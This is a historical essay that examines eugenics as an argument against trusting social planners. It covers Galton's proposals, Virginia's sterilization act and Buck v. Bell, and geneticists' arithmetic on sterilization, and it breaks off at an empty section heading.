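# Eugenics as an argument against trusting social planners, and its use in debates about new technology

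## The argument and its background

Eugenics is the project of improving the inherited traits of a population by influencing who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883 from a Greek term meaning "good in stock". In the first half of the twentieth century, many governments adopted eugenic policies and sterilized several hundred thousand people. Nazi Germany went on to murder disabled people in the name of eugenics.

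Eugenic policies were either negative, discouraging or preventing births among people judged unfit, or positive, encouraging births among people judged fit. In *The eugenics debate isn't over*, the bioethicist Gry Wester (2020) gives the "fitter family" contests held across the United States as an example of positive eugenics, and adds that governments pursued negative eugenics mostly by coercion.

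Writers now use this history as an argument against trusting social planners, that is, officials, experts or reformers who design a policy to change how a whole population lives or reproduces. The argument runs as follows:

1. Experts proposed a careful and humane form of selective breeding.
2. They gave assurances that the known faults of such a scheme were absent from theirs.
3. The programmes that followed did grave harm.
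4. Planners today give similar assurances about their own schemes.
5. So these assurances deserve little trust.

Premise 4 is about the claim that a new scheme has fixed what was wrong with the old programmes. The argument is needed when a planner agrees that those programmes were wrong, names the fault, and makes this claim. A listener then has to ask whether the planner has found what really caused the harm, and whether the fix will last once other people are running the scheme. The argument is not needed against someone who wants to bring back the sterilization laws of the 1920s, because the record of those laws is enough to reject the proposal.

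Claims of this sort are common in debates about reprogenetics, the technologies that affect which genes a future child has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) sets out the case for liberal eugenics, the view that parents, not states, may choose their children's genes. Its defenders hold that the old programmes were coercive, served the state and rested on bad genetics, and that present practice has none of these features. In *Legacies of eugenics* (2022), the historian Marius Turda reports a widespread belief that genomics will at last permit a "scientific eugenics" without the "excesses" of the past. He rejects that hope, arguing that the aim of controlling reproduction has not changed. The online essay *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* makes a more guarded case that the old faults can be corrected. It says that blaming coercion alone is too easy and tries to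 build barriers against each of the ideas that led to abuse, but concedes that this probably cannot be done with perfect confidence.

### Three versions of the argument

People who appeal to eugenics in this way may be making any of three claims. The claims rest on different facts, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

The slippery-slope argument is a causal claim that accepting a mild policy makes a harmful one more likely later. For this to be true, something in the mild policy must help bring about the harmful one. For example, officials might use a register of families, drawn up for research, to decide whom to sterilize. A public used to rewarding "fit" parents might object less when the state restrains "unfit" ones. The effect must also be large enough to matter, and there must be no reliable way to stop at a policy short of the harmful one. The designers of the mild policy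 need not be dishonest, or even mistaken about what their own policy will do. Evidence for the argument would be a harsh programme that grew out of a mild one and would have been less likely without it.

The track-record argument does without any such mechanism. It is an inference from past cases: similar schemes with similar assurances failed, so the new scheme is likely to fail too. Elementary probability shows where the assurance comes in. Once a planner has given one, the odds that the scheme is harmful are

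odds of harm before the assurance × (chance of an assurance if the scheme is harmful ÷ chance of an assurance if it is harmless).

If planners of harmful schemes promised safety just as often as planners of harmless ones, the fraction in brackets is 1, and the promise should not change the listener's estimate of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that half the schemes of some kind did grave harm, and that nine in ten planners promised safety, whether or not their schemes turned out to be harmful. The chance of harm is one half both before and after the promise, so the listener has only the record of similar schemes to go on.

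The track-record argument works only if schemes of the relevant kind have a high rate of harm, and if the bad schemes came with assurances about as often as the good ones. Both conditions depend on which schemes count as similar. Counting only compulsory sterilization programmes gives a much higher rate of harm than counting every public health campaign, and a rate cannot be calculated from a list that contains only disasters.

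The third version, called here the limited-planner argument, attributes the failures to planners' ignorance and self-interest. It requires that the planners lacked knowledge they needed, that private interests made them slow to notice this, and that planners today are in much the same position. It is the broadest of the three because it could apply to any technocratic reform, meaning a policy justified mainly by expert knowledge and carried out with little say for the people it affects.

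Much of the material for the argument comes from the historian Thomas Leonard. His *Progressive Era Origins of the Regulatory State and the Economist as Expert* (2015) studies American economists between 1885 and 1918, who wanted independent agencies run by experts and were also building their own careers. Francis Amasa Walker told the American Economic Association in 1888 that advising government would raise public interest in economics and bring the subject more students. In 1910 Henry Farnam of Yale compared economic reform to surgery, which had once done patients more harm than good but had grown bolder as knowledge improved. Farnam said economists now knew enough to make their own cures "more effective and less dangerous". He was in effect claiming that economics had repaired its earlier faults, but Leonard points out that he named no discovery in economics to match the germ theory of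 disease. The new economists no longer shared the doubts of John Stuart Mill, who had warned two generations earlier that governments were badly informed and their employees often corrupt.

Leonard's article is about economists and economic regulation. Leonard's book *Illiberal Reformers* is about their link to eugenics, which has become a political weapon. *The Left's Dirty Little Secret*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, drew the lesson that eugenics was at the very centre of the Progressive programme, along with "supreme confidence" in government by experts. Other scholars dispute the history. Marshall Steinbaum and Bernard Weisberger accused Leonard of "motivated history" and cherry-picked quotations, and Phillip Magness defended the book against them in *The Progressive Legacy Rolls On*. This dispute matters a lot to anyone who wants to blame one political party for eugenics.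 The limited-planner argument can hold whichever side is right, so long as confident experts of some party were ignorant and had something to gain.

### How voluntary were Galton's proposals?

People often tell the argument as a story of decline, in which Galton, the well-meaning founder of eugenics, proposed voluntary measures and cruder followers made them compulsory. One speaker in *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, tells it this way, though Galton's own writings don't fit the story so neatly.

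Galton (1822–1911), a half-cousin of Charles Darwin, was a scientist who devised the statistical idea of correlation and the first reliable method of comparing fingerprints. In his January 1873 article *Hereditary Improvement*, he promised a scheme "perfectly in accordance with the moral sense of the present time". A society would begin by collecting facts about heredity. Schoolmasters, ministers, doctors and employers would help it compile biographies, measurements and photographs of families in sample districts, quietly, to avoid arousing prejudice. Gifted families would learn of one another, take pride in their standing and intermarry. After a couple of generations the society's register might hold 300,000 names, one per cent of the British population. Galton asked for "no direct steps at first beyond simple enquiry" and denied any thought of coercing people over whom they married.

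In a letter to Galton of 4 January 1873, Darwin doubted whether the article had made clear how the registered families would be kept superior, or how they would improve further.

Galton was harsher near the end of the article. He expected the gifted class, once in power, to treat other people kindly so long as they remained celibate. If they went on having children of inferior quality, he wrote, the state might one day regard them as "enemies" who had "forfeited all claims to kindness". He was making a forecast and did not ask anyone to act on it, but the forecast belongs to the same plan as the article's gentler passages.

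In a 1901 lecture reprinted in *Essays in Eugenics*, Galton (1909) assumed that "civic worth" follows the bell curve, as height does. He divided the population into classes and calculated how many sons of the highest class each would produce if people married within their own class. Thirty-five couples in the top class would have six such sons between them, while 2,500 couples just above the average would have three. A top couple would therefore produce about 143 times as many, and Galton concluded that raising the birth rate of the best stock was "far more important" than lowering that of the worst. He suggested that universities could award diplomas to outstanding young people, and that dowries, healthy houses at low rents and public honours could encourage them to marry each other, the women at 21 or 22 instead of 28 or 29.

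The lecture itself had two visible weak points. Galton matched his classes to Charles Booth's survey of London to show that worth was distributed as the theory required. But Booth's survey ranked people largely by how much and how regularly they earned, so the comparison could not separate inherited ability from poverty. Galton also admitted that nobody had measured how well promise in youth predicts performance in later life, although the diplomas depended on that prediction.

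This was mostly positive eugenics, and voluntary. But in the same lecture, Galton approvingly reported the view that habitual criminals should be segregated "under merciful surveillance" and "peremptorily denied opportunities for producing offspring". He thought this would cause "no unwarrantable hardship". In another essay in the volume, he surveyed the marriage rules of many societies, including the ban on polygamy and the ancient Jewish duty to marry a brother's childless widow. He argued that since people had accepted these rules, they might one day accept equally strict limits for eugenic purposes.

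Galton stated his view of compulsion most plainly in his autobiography, *Memories of My Life*. He called it a misrepresentation to say that eugenics meant compulsory unions, as in animal breeding, but in the next lines he called for "stern compulsion" to stop people seriously afflicted by "lunacy, feeble-mindedness, habitual criminality, and pauperism" from having children freely. This might be done by seclusion, or by some method "yet to be devised" that a humane public would accept. Galton went further in his unpublished novel *Kantsaywhere*. As Adam Mastroianni recounts in Experimental History's *How to keep cakes moist and cause the greatest tragedies*, officials in the novel's imaginary country examine everyone and forbid those with low marks to have children. People who disobey face fines, boycott, deportation or segregation for life.

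Galton's promise of freedom covered the choice of a partner but not everyone's right to have children. Premise 1 should therefore say "careful and humane" rather than "voluntary". This also complicates the slippery-slope version of the argument, because some of the later coercion was already in Galton's programme and so cannot be explained as a slide away from it.

Eugenicists did offer assurances, and Galton gave the best-known one in 1904: "What Nature does blindly, slowly, and ruthlessly, man may do providently, quickly, and kindly." He meant that natural selection works by letting the weak die, and that eugenics would spare them this by preventing their birth. He also cautioned, as a responsible planner would, that over-zeal and hasty action would do harm, that more research had to come first, and that advocates should claim no more for eugenics than the future would confirm. His stated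 reason each time was that disappointed hopes would discredit the science or provoke a reaction against it. He gave no comparable warning about what over-zealous officials might do to the people they judged unfit.

### Spread and scientific standing

Galton expected eugenics to be treated first as an academic question, then as a practical one, and finally "like a new religion". It quickly gained academic standing. The *American Journal of Sociology* opened its July 1904 issue with Galton's *Eugenics* (1904), the paper that contained the sentence about nature. That autumn Galton gave the University of London £1,500 for a research fellowship in the subject. The *Pall Mall Gazette*, in a notice reprinted in the Sociological Society's *Eugenics* (1905), praised the society for giving him a platform. In the discussion printed with the paper, the writer Benjamin Kidd welcomed it but warned against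 expecting too much yet from statistical methods. He thought a real science of society had to come first, which is an early and polite form of the limited-planner argument.

By the 1920s, according to Turda, most countries had a national eugenics society. Universities and government agencies paid for research, and international congresses met in New York in 1921 and 1932. The congresses' emblem was a tree whose roots bore the names of established sciences. The movement took hold in Britain, the United States, Germany, Scandinavia and Brazil. An essay in The Conversation also counts Mexico, Iran and China among its keenest adherents, and reports no trace of white supremacist ideology there. Local versions of eugenics differed widely. According to Turda, the term meant many things to many people, and its users sometimes left it vague on purpose.

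Turda finds that eugenics had supporters on the left and the right, each willing for their own reasons to sacrifice the "unfit" to the "fit". The essay in The Conversation calls it primarily a progressive cause, tied to the belief that a scientific state could promote human welfare. Supporters included Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone; Margaret Sanger, the birth control campaigner; and W. E. B. Du Bois, the black American scholar. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld a state's compulsory sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell* by eight votes to one.

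Historians disagree about how to describe the science of eugenics. Randall Hansen (2018), in a review of Leonard's *Illiberal Reformers*, endorses Leonard's view that eugenics was accepted science, not a marginal pseudo-science. Turda writes that no credible evidence supported its main claims about crime, poverty and disability. These judgements are compatible, because Hansen is describing what qualified people believed and Turda is describing what they had grounds to believe. It was far easier for an outsider in the 1920s to see that experts accepted eugenics than to see that they lacked grounds for it. The professors, journals and congresses were public, but the errors lay in family studies and theories of inheritance that few laymen could check.

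## Virginia's redrafted sterilization law and Buck v. Bell

The sterilization law that the United States Supreme Court upheld in *Buck v. Bell* was a revised version of laws that other courts had rejected. Aubrey Strode, the lawyer who wrote it, said in *Sterilization of Defectives* (*Virginia Law Review*, 1925) that the state's new act "reflects a diligent effort to avoid the defects" to which judges elsewhere had objected.

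### What was wrong with the earlier laws

Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilization law in 1907, and by 1922 fifteen states had done the same. Harry Laughlin, assistant director of the Eugenics Record Office, a research centre at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, tracked what happened to such legislation. His *Eugenical Sterilization in the United States* (1922) listed six vetoes by governors: two in Pennsylvania and one each in Oregon, Vermont, Nebraska and Idaho. Oregon's voters rejected a law by referendum in 1913, by 53,319 votes to 41,767. Courts had ruled on the laws of eight states and upheld only Washington's, which used sterilization as a punishment for certain crimes.

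Most of the judges' objections rested on two clauses of the Fourteenth Amendment. One guarantees due process, a fair procedure before the state takes away a person's liberty. Indiana's supreme court held in 1921 that the state's law failed this test, because a prisoner could not cross-examine the experts who had picked him for the operation, dispute their science or call experts of his own. The other clause guarantees equal protection of the laws. New Jersey's court relied on it in 1913 in the case of Alice Smith, an epileptic woman who had lived in a state institution since 1902 and had not had an attack for five years. The law applied only to inmates of such institutions. The court pointed out that inmates were the epileptics least likely to have children, since the state already confined them, and that far more epileptics lived outside.

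The encyclopedia article *Sterilization Act of 1924* reports that Strode attributed the governors' vetoes to similar problems, either a lack of due process or unequal treatment between asylum residents and other citizens.

The New Jersey judges had also asked how far a government could go in "the theoretical betterment of society" by operating on people who had done nothing wrong. Strode quoted this passage but noted that no court had denied states the power to sterilize, provided that the law gave due process and treated everyone in the affected class alike. He therefore had only a few faults to correct. Some state judges had also doubted the science of eugenics, but he could not resolve that doubt by redrafting the law.

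### Why Virginia's asylum superintendents wanted a law

*Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, by the legal historian Paul Lombardo (1985), reconstructs the origins of the Virginia act from Strode's private papers and the minutes of the boards that ran the state's asylums. The central figure was Albert Priddy, a doctor and superintendent of the State Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, near Lynchburg. "Feeble-minded" was a loose label for people officials thought mentally deficient, and Priddy applied it freely to women whose sexual conduct he disapproved of.

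In 1916 Strode, then a state senator, wrote an amendment that let the Colony give patients whatever "moral, medical and surgical treatment" its managers thought proper. It did not mention sterilization. Within days after the amendment took effect, Priddy asked the Colony's board for permission to sterilize eight women. Irving Whitehead, a director, recommended that the board agree, and he kept making motions to approve such requests until he left in 1917.

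Willie Mallory and her daughter Jessie were among the last women whose operations Whitehead approved. Police had raided the family's home in Richmond in 1916 while Willie's husband, George, was away working at a sawmill. A commission then declared Willie and two of her daughters feeble-minded. Willie later testified that the examining doctor had said, "I can't get that woman in", and that a probation officer had told him to write that she was "unable to control her nerves".

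George Mallory hired a lawyer. Because officials had not followed the commitment procedure, a court freed the younger daughter, Nannie, before Priddy had sterilized her. Willie Mallory's suit for damages failed because the jury accepted Priddy's defence that her operation was medically necessary. But the judge reportedly warned Priddy not to sterilize anyone else until the law changed. Joseph DeJarnette, who ran the state hospital at Staunton, recalled that the suit "frightened all the superintendents in the State".

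The superintendents' first sterilization bill got only one vote in committee. In 1920 Strode got two narrower acts passed, one to pay superintendents' legal costs and one declaring that all current inmates had been lawfully committed. Priddy kept campaigning, but said that "No one could be more opposed to a drastic and far-reaching law". He wanted sterilization only for "delinquent" women in state institutions, where he thought it was the only solution. Lombardo finds that the bill finally passed because of a budget crisis. In September 1923 the governor told the state hospital board to cut spending, and the board proposed sterilizing patients "under proper safeguards" so that they could leave and support themselves.

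### From the model law to the Virginia act

By then Laughlin had written a model law for states to copy. He declared the experimental period over and wrote that "it is now possible to enact a just and eugenically effective statute". The publisher printed 3,000 copies of his book. Laughlin sent them to scholars, asylum directors (including Priddy), and Chief Justice William Howard Taft, who later voted to uphold Virginia's act.

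*Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, reprints the model law in full. Its list of "socially inadequate" classes included the blind, the deaf, orphans and paupers, and the law also covered some healthy people who might pass on a hidden defect. Strode borrowed much of Laughlin's wording for Virginia's law but covered far fewer people. He also left out most of the provisions that separated the people who ran an asylum from those who judged its patients.

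| | Laughlin's model law (1922) | Virginia's act (1924) |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Anyone in the state, inside or outside an institution | Inmates of five state institutions |
| Who asks for the operation | A full-time state eugenicist appointed by the governor | The superintendent of the patient's institution |
| Who decides first | A court, with a jury of six if either side demands one | The institution's own board of directors |
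| Who speaks for the patient | A lawyer, at the state's expense if necessary | A guardian paid by the institution, and a lawyer if the patient has one |

Under Laughlin's version, a state eugenicist would have had the sole job of finding candidates for sterilization and the power to have people arrested, but the patient's first hearing would have been in court.

The Virginia act became law on 20 March 1924. It attracted little notice, because the press was more interested in a ban on interracial marriage passed the same day. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to provide for the sexual sterilization of inmates* (1924) opens with an assurance that sterilization would take place "under careful safeguard and by competent and conscientious authority". The procedure was as follows:

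1. **Petition.** A superintendent who thought that sterilizing an inmate would be best for both the inmate and society presented a sworn petition to the institution's board.
2. **Notice.** At least thirty days before the hearing, the inmate received a copy of the petition and a written notice of the time and place. Any guardian received the same papers, as did the parents of a minor.
3. **Guardian.** If the inmate had no guardian, the local circuit court appointed one "to defend the rights and interests" of the inmate. The institution paid the guardian up to $25.
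4. **Hearing.** The inmate could attend and have a lawyer, and the board kept a written record of the evidence. To order the operation, the board had to find that the inmate was insane, idiotic, imbecile, feeble-minded or epileptic and would probably have "socially inadequate offspring" with the same affliction. It also had to find that the operation would not damage the inmate's health and would benefit both the inmate and society.
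5. **Appeal.** The inmate had thirty days to appeal to the circuit court, which could hear new evidence. Either side could then ask the state's highest court to review the case on the trial record. No operation could take place while an appeal was pending.

A further clause protected everyone who lawfully took part from civil and criminal liability. Superintendents had wanted this protection since the Mallory suit.

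### How the safeguards worked for Carrie Buck

In August 1924 Priddy brought the Colony's board eighteen petitions. He suggested testing the act in court before anyone operated, and the board hired Strode to prepare the case. Strode told the board he thought his drafting had settled the due process question. He was less sure about equal protection, because the act, like New Jersey's, applied only to inmates.

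They chose Carrie Buck, who was eighteen. Her foster parents, Mr and Mrs Dobbs, had sought her commitment while she was pregnant and unmarried. Her mother, Emma, was already in the Colony. The directors who heard the petition belonged to the board that had just ordered the test case. When Strode asked Buck whether she had anything to say, she answered, "No sir, I have not, it is up to my people."

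The court appointed Robert Shelton as her guardian. Lombardo found that for at least ten years Shelton was the only guardian the Colony's inmates had, and that he sometimes represented as many as twenty-five at once. The work was so light that he agreed to take less than the statutory fee.

The board told Shelton to hire "some competent lawyer" for the appeal, and he hired Irving Whitehead, the former director who had approved Priddy's earlier sterilizations. Whitehead and Strode were lifelong friends who had grown up on neighbouring farms. A Colony building named partly after Whitehead had opened two months before Buck arrived. Six days before the trial, Strode recommended Whitehead for a government post. Strode also negotiated Whitehead's fees, which the Colony paid.

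At the trial in November 1924, Strode called eight local witnesses, two Virginia doctors and a field researcher from the Eugenics Record Office, while Whitehead called no witnesses. Seven of Strode's eleven witnesses had either never met Carrie Buck or would not give an opinion on her mental condition.

Strode also submitted a written deposition from Laughlin, who had never examined Buck. In the copy posted by The New Atlantis (2013), Laughlin begins by "granting the truth" of facts that Priddy had supplied. Priddy admitted in the same material that it was "impossible to get intelligent and satisfactory data" about the family, yet Laughlin concluded that the chance of a non-hereditary cause was "exceptionally remote". Both men knew that Buck had reached the sixth grade in five years of schooling. Laughlin counted this against her because it was all she had achieved in a good foster home.

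Lombardo found from the school register that Buck had made normal progress. The year before she left, a teacher had recommended her for promotion with the comment "very good" for both conduct and lessons. Whitehead did not present the register or call the teacher as a witness. Priddy had also implied that Buck was illegitimate, but her parents had married in 1896, ten years before her birth, and Lombardo found no record of a divorce up to 1920.

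The case for heredity needed evidence of feeble-mindedness in a third generation, and Buck's infant daughter, Vivian, was used to supply it. A Red Cross nurse thought that Vivian was "not quite normal" at about seven months old. Vivian died of an infectious disease at eight, after two years at school. Lombardo, in *Eugenic Sterilization Laws*, reports that she earned mostly Bs in first grade, with an A for conduct, and once made the honour roll. Nobody could have known in 1924 how she would do at school, but a competent lawyer could have asked how anyone diagnosed feeble-mindedness in an infant.

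Officials treated Buck's pregnancy as proof of immorality. In a 1982 interview with Lombardo, she said that Mrs Dobbs's nephew had raped her in the summer of 1923, while Mrs Dobbs was away. Her account, given decades later, is the only direct evidence, but the trial record fits it. A social worker testified that Mr Dobbs had reported the pregnancy and wanted Buck sent to an institution. The couple said they had noticed her peculiarities from birth, although she had come to them at three or four. They told Priddy they would gladly take her back once he had sterilized her, and Whitehead never questioned them.

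Lombardo infers that Whitehead lost on purpose. Whitehead's friendship with the opposing lawyer would not prove this, but the board's minutes are stronger evidence. In December 1925, after losing in Virginia's highest court, Whitehead appeared with Strode before the Colony's directors, his client's opponents. The two lawyers advised that the case was "in admirable shape to go to the court of last resort". Whitehead also knew the arguments he had left out. In 1927, after the Supreme Court had ruled and protests had begun, he argued for the first time that competent medical authorities all over the country denied the benefits of sterilization, in a request for a rehearing that the Court refused.

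### What the judges saw

Virginia's highest court had upheld the act in November 1925. West (1925), writing for the court in *Buck v. Bell*, defined due process as a decision by an impartial tribunal after notice and a chance to be heard. He found that the Colony had acted "strictly in conformity with the statute", but did not ask whether its board was impartial. He rejected the equal protection argument, reasoning that a feeble-minded woman outside the Colony could be committed to it and then sterilized too.

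The United States Supreme Court agreed on 2 May 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the act's "very careful provisions" protected patients from abuse, and that a superintendent had to follow them before anyone could operate. He described the steps one by one and concluded that Buck had undoubtedly received due process. He took the lower courts' findings of fact as given and said that the principle behind compulsory vaccination "is broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". His best-known line was "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Priddy himself had classed both Carrie and Emma Buck as "morons", a milder grade than "imbecile" on the intelligence scale of the time.

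Officials had followed the act, as the courts found, but everyone with a duty to protect Carrie Buck before the case reached a court depended on the people who wanted to sterilize her. Priddy's own board judged his petition, the Colony paid her guardian, and the guardian picked Whitehead, one of the Colony's former directors, as her lawyer. The higher courts worked from the trial record, so the appeals could have made up for this only if someone had put the missing facts before the trial judge, which was Whitehead's job.

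Nannie Mallory's release shows that procedure could protect a patient from the same superintendent. She had a father outside the Colony and a lawyer he had chosen. Strode's redraft did not give other inmates an independent advocate of this kind. He had considered what judges would strike down rather than what had harmed patients. Willie Mallory had been harmed by a dubious diagnosis and a superintendent with too much power. The new act still let superintendents select the patients, and it protected them from lawsuits if they followed the steps.

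The three friends behind the case needed to collude only to win the test case. Later inmates had no staged lawsuit, but they still faced the same board with the same guardian. This counts against the objection that the case was a conspiracy and so is weak evidence about planners in general, though Lombardo himself puts more weight on these men and their private motives than on the popularity of eugenics.

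An outsider in 1924 could have seen from the act, which was public, that the institution's board would judge its own superintendent's request. Whitehead's reports to the other side, however, were in private minutes, and scholars did not describe them until the 1980s.

### What followed

John Bell, who had succeeded Priddy as superintendent and given the case its name, sterilized Carrie Buck on 19 October 1927. The Colony then placed her with a family as a domestic servant and kept the right to recall her. She later married, sang in a church choir and read a great deal, and she died in 1983. Within a year of the ruling Bell needed extra money for a surgeon, and by 1933 the Colony was calling sterilization its most important function. According to Cardinal News' *100 years ago Virginia authorized forced sterilizations and a paper genocide* (2024), the Colony and DeJarnette's hospital at Staunton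 performed more sterilizations than any other institution in the state. The superintendents of both had helped get the law passed.

Lombardo estimates that Virginia sterilized more than 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972, while a lower count gives a little over 7,000. He estimates that about 3,000 people had been sterilized nationwide by 1924, some 2,500 of them in California, and that the total eventually passed 60,000 under the laws of 33 states. Wellerstein gives a national total of over 64,000. The true figures may be higher, because doctors could record a sterilization as treatment for disease, as Priddy did after the Mallory suit. Twenty states passed sterilization laws in the ten years after the ruling, most closely modelled on Virginia's. Germany's 1933 law also drew on Laughlin's model.

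The Supreme Court considered sterilization again in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma had ordered the sterilization of Jack Skinner, who had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery, under a law aimed at repeat offenders. The Court struck the law down. Justice William O. Douglas noted that it would sterilize a man who stole chickens three times but spare one who embezzled three times, and that nobody had shown that heredity followed this legal distinction. But the Court did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*. Collin Derrig explains in *Buck v. Bell in the Aftermath of Dobbs v. Jackson* that the Court distinguished the Virginia act partly by its procedure, so the act's safeguards on paper helped to protect the decision a second time. Sterilizations in institutions continued until the 1970s.

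Virginia repealed the act in 1974. Former patients then sued the state in *Poe v. Lynchburg*, and many said nobody had told them what their operation was for, although the act required written notice. In 1981 a federal district court rejected their constitutional claim, relying on *Buck v. Bell*. The state settled the rest of the case in 1985 by paying for a publicity campaign and a telephone line for people who wanted to know whether doctors had sterilized them. It did not agree to notify known patients individually.

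The Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*, according to the introduction to the act in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Chapter 46B of the Code of Virginia § 1095h–m (1924)* (1924). In 2025 Derrig urged the justices to overrule it if a suitable case arose, arguing that their predecessors had failed to ask whether states would provide real due process or only the appearance of it. Thirty-one states and the District of Columbia still allowed some form of involuntary sterilization in 2022, and seventeen of them allowed it for minors. Parents or guardians can often apply for it, and the usual justification is now that a disabled person could not look after a child.

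## What critics said at the time, and how eugenicists answered

Seven years before Virginia passed its sterilization law, a Cambridge geneticist calculated that such a policy would take thousands of years to eliminate feeble-mindedness. Other critics attacked the family studies behind the laws, or denied that officials had the right to decide who could have children. Eugenicists knew of these objections and answered many of them. How far an outsider could have foreseen the harm depends on which objections were sound and how convincing the answers seemed at the time.

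### The arithmetic of sterilization

Most geneticists of the 1910s assumed that feeble-mindedness was a recessive trait caused by a single gene. On this theory, a person who inherited a faulty copy of the gene from each parent would be feeble-minded. A person with only one faulty copy would be a carrier, who looks healthy but can pass it on. Sterilizing all the feeble-minded people would leave the carriers free to have children.

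If a fraction q of all copies of the gene in a population are faulty, and people choose their partners without regard to the trait, then q² of the population are affected and 2q(1 − q) are carriers. The mathematician G. H. Hardy and the German doctor Wilhelm Weinberg independently found this rule, known as the Hardy–Weinberg rule, in 1908. *Century of Hardy–Weinberg Equilibrium* compares it to Newton's first law of motion, because the frequencies stay the same until something disturbs them.

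Sterilization is one such disturbance. If no affected person has children, the parents of the next generation are the remaining 1 − q² of the population. The only faulty copies among them belong to carriers, and half of each carrier's copies are faulty. The new frequency is therefore q(1 − q) ÷ (1 − q²), which simplifies to q ÷ (1 + q). Repeating the step for n generations gives

q(n) = q(0) / (1 + n q(0))

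where q(0) is the frequency at the start. Put another way, 1/q goes up by one in each generation. If 1 per cent of people are affected, q(0) is 0.1, because 0.1 squared is 0.01, and the numbers run as follows:

| Generations of sterilization | Frequency of the faulty gene | Affected people per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 83 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 59 |
| 22 | 0.031 | 10 |
| 90 | 0.010 | 1 |

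Progress slows because healthy carriers hold a growing share of the faulty copies, from 90 per cent at the start of this example to 99 per cent at the end.

Edward East, a Harvard geneticist, drew attention to these hidden carriers in 1917. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026), in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, describe how he took the recessive theory from the American psychologist Henry Goddard and estimated that 3 Americans in 1,000 were feeble-minded. Reginald Punnett, the professor of genetics at Cambridge, then consulted Hardy and worked out how long it would take to bring East's figure down to 1 in 100,000. His answer was "something over 250 generations, or about 8000 years". (The formula gives just under 300 generations.)

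Critics of eugenics quoted Punnett's figures for years, but he was a committed eugenicist himself. He concluded that the policy was too weak and proposed identifying carriers and restricting their reproduction too. This would have covered far more people, since East estimated that carriers made up about a tenth of the population.

The best-known reply came from R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, in the *Eugenics Review* in 1924. Fisher used Punnett's assumptions but calculated the effect in the first generation instead of the ninetieth. The number of affected people would fall by 17.4 per cent in one generation, from 100 per 10,000 to about 83, and by over 40 per cent in three. He said this would reduce a load of "public expenditure and personal misery". For a condition affecting only 3 people in 1,000, Fisher put the first-generation fall at over 11 per cent, though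 the formula gives about 10.

Fisher also disputed Punnett's assumptions, arguing that feeble-minded people tended to marry each other (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021, *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*). If the condition was recessive, all the children of two affected parents would have it, so sterilization would reduce it faster than Punnett had calculated. Hardy (1908) had warned that his own result held only for random mating.

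Punnett and Fisher described the same curve, and both were right about it. Sterilization would have been useless for eliminating a recessive trait and moderately effective for reducing a common one. The weak point was their starting assumption, which Fisher accepted only in part. He wrote in the same article that nobody responsible would claim that all cases were genetically alike. But he relied on Goddard's data for his point about marriage, and later researchers found bias and fabrication in Goddard's work. In 1934 a government committee that included Fisher dismissed that work as "unscientific". *The Biology of Stupidity* (Barker, 1989) quotes the committee's remark that Goddard's instructions to his field workers were so slanted that the workers naturally "succeeded in finding what they were told to seek".

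### Did eugenics rest on an elementary mistake?

The historian Diane Paul (2001), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, rejects the common account that eugenicists failed to understand hidden carriers and that support for eugenics faded once geneticists explained the mathematics. She had also examined this account in work with the biologist Hamish Spencer.

Some eugenicists did overestimate how quickly their policies would work. In 1912 Charles Davenport, who ran the Eugenics Record Office, promised that segregating "defectives" for one generation would reduce their number in the next "to practically nothing". By the early 1920s geneticists understood the error well, but Paul found no committed eugenicist who gave up eugenics because of it. Their case didn't depend on such rapid success. They thought feeble-mindedness was common, so they were mainly interested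 in the early generations of selection, when it would decline fastest, and most would have settled for a small reduction. Herbert Jennings, an American geneticist who did much to explain the mathematics to the public, wrote that "every case saved is a gain".

The common account also fits the dates poorly. The main discoveries came between 1904 and 1918, but several countries passed their first compulsory sterilization laws between 1933 and 1940. Paul attributes the later disgrace of eugenics mostly to the Nazi atrocities and to the civil rights, patients' rights and women's movements of the 1960s and 1970s. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen disagrees, and attributes much of the decline of eugenics in the 1940s and 1950s to growing knowledge of heredity. Paul concedes that her evidence comes mainly from geneticists, whose opinions may have differed from those of doctors, social workers or the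 public. Still, her chronology makes it unlikely that the mathematics alone changed many minds.

The dispute affects how much to trust later assurances. If better genetics ended eugenics, a geneticist who says the science has improved is offering a real safeguard. Paul notes that this account serves geneticists' interests, because it implies that their predecessors proved reliable in the end and that they can be trusted too.

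A more damaging scientific objection was that nobody had shown feeble-mindedness to be inherited in this way. David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London made a version of this objection in 1913. Cain, in *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, summarizes his charge that Davenport's office used "fallacious methods of reasoning". Thomas Hunt Morgan, the leading experimental geneticist in America, complained to Davenport in a 1915 letter about "reckless statements" in the *Journal of Heredity*. By 1922 he was objecting in print to "premature conclusions drawn from insufficient evidence".

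Laymen could find these doubts without reading the specialist journals. A 1928 New Zealand newspaper article, *Mental Deficiency*, described the theory of single genes for such traits as dead, and cited Morgan's view that a single gene for feeble-mindedness was an extravagant claim. Laymen would have found it harder to decide what followed from this. Heron was himself a eugenicist, and attacked Davenport for holding back the true progress of eugenics. William Bateson, who named genetics and kept his distance from the Eugenics Society, still thought the state could rightly stop the feeble-minded from having children. An outsider who consulted geneticists would have heard serious doubts about the evidence, but would also have found that most of them approved of the policy.

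Davenport may have known how weak his evidence was. *Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics* (Thomas Matthew Morgan, 2024) compares Davenport with his friend Thomas Hunt Morgan and concludes that the two men understood scientific method in much the same way. On this reading, Davenport wrote as a careful scientist or as a campaigner as it suited him. That would support the limited-planner argument's claim about self-interest more than its claim about ignorance, though it is a judgement about one man.

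### Chesterton, Wedgwood and the Catholic Church

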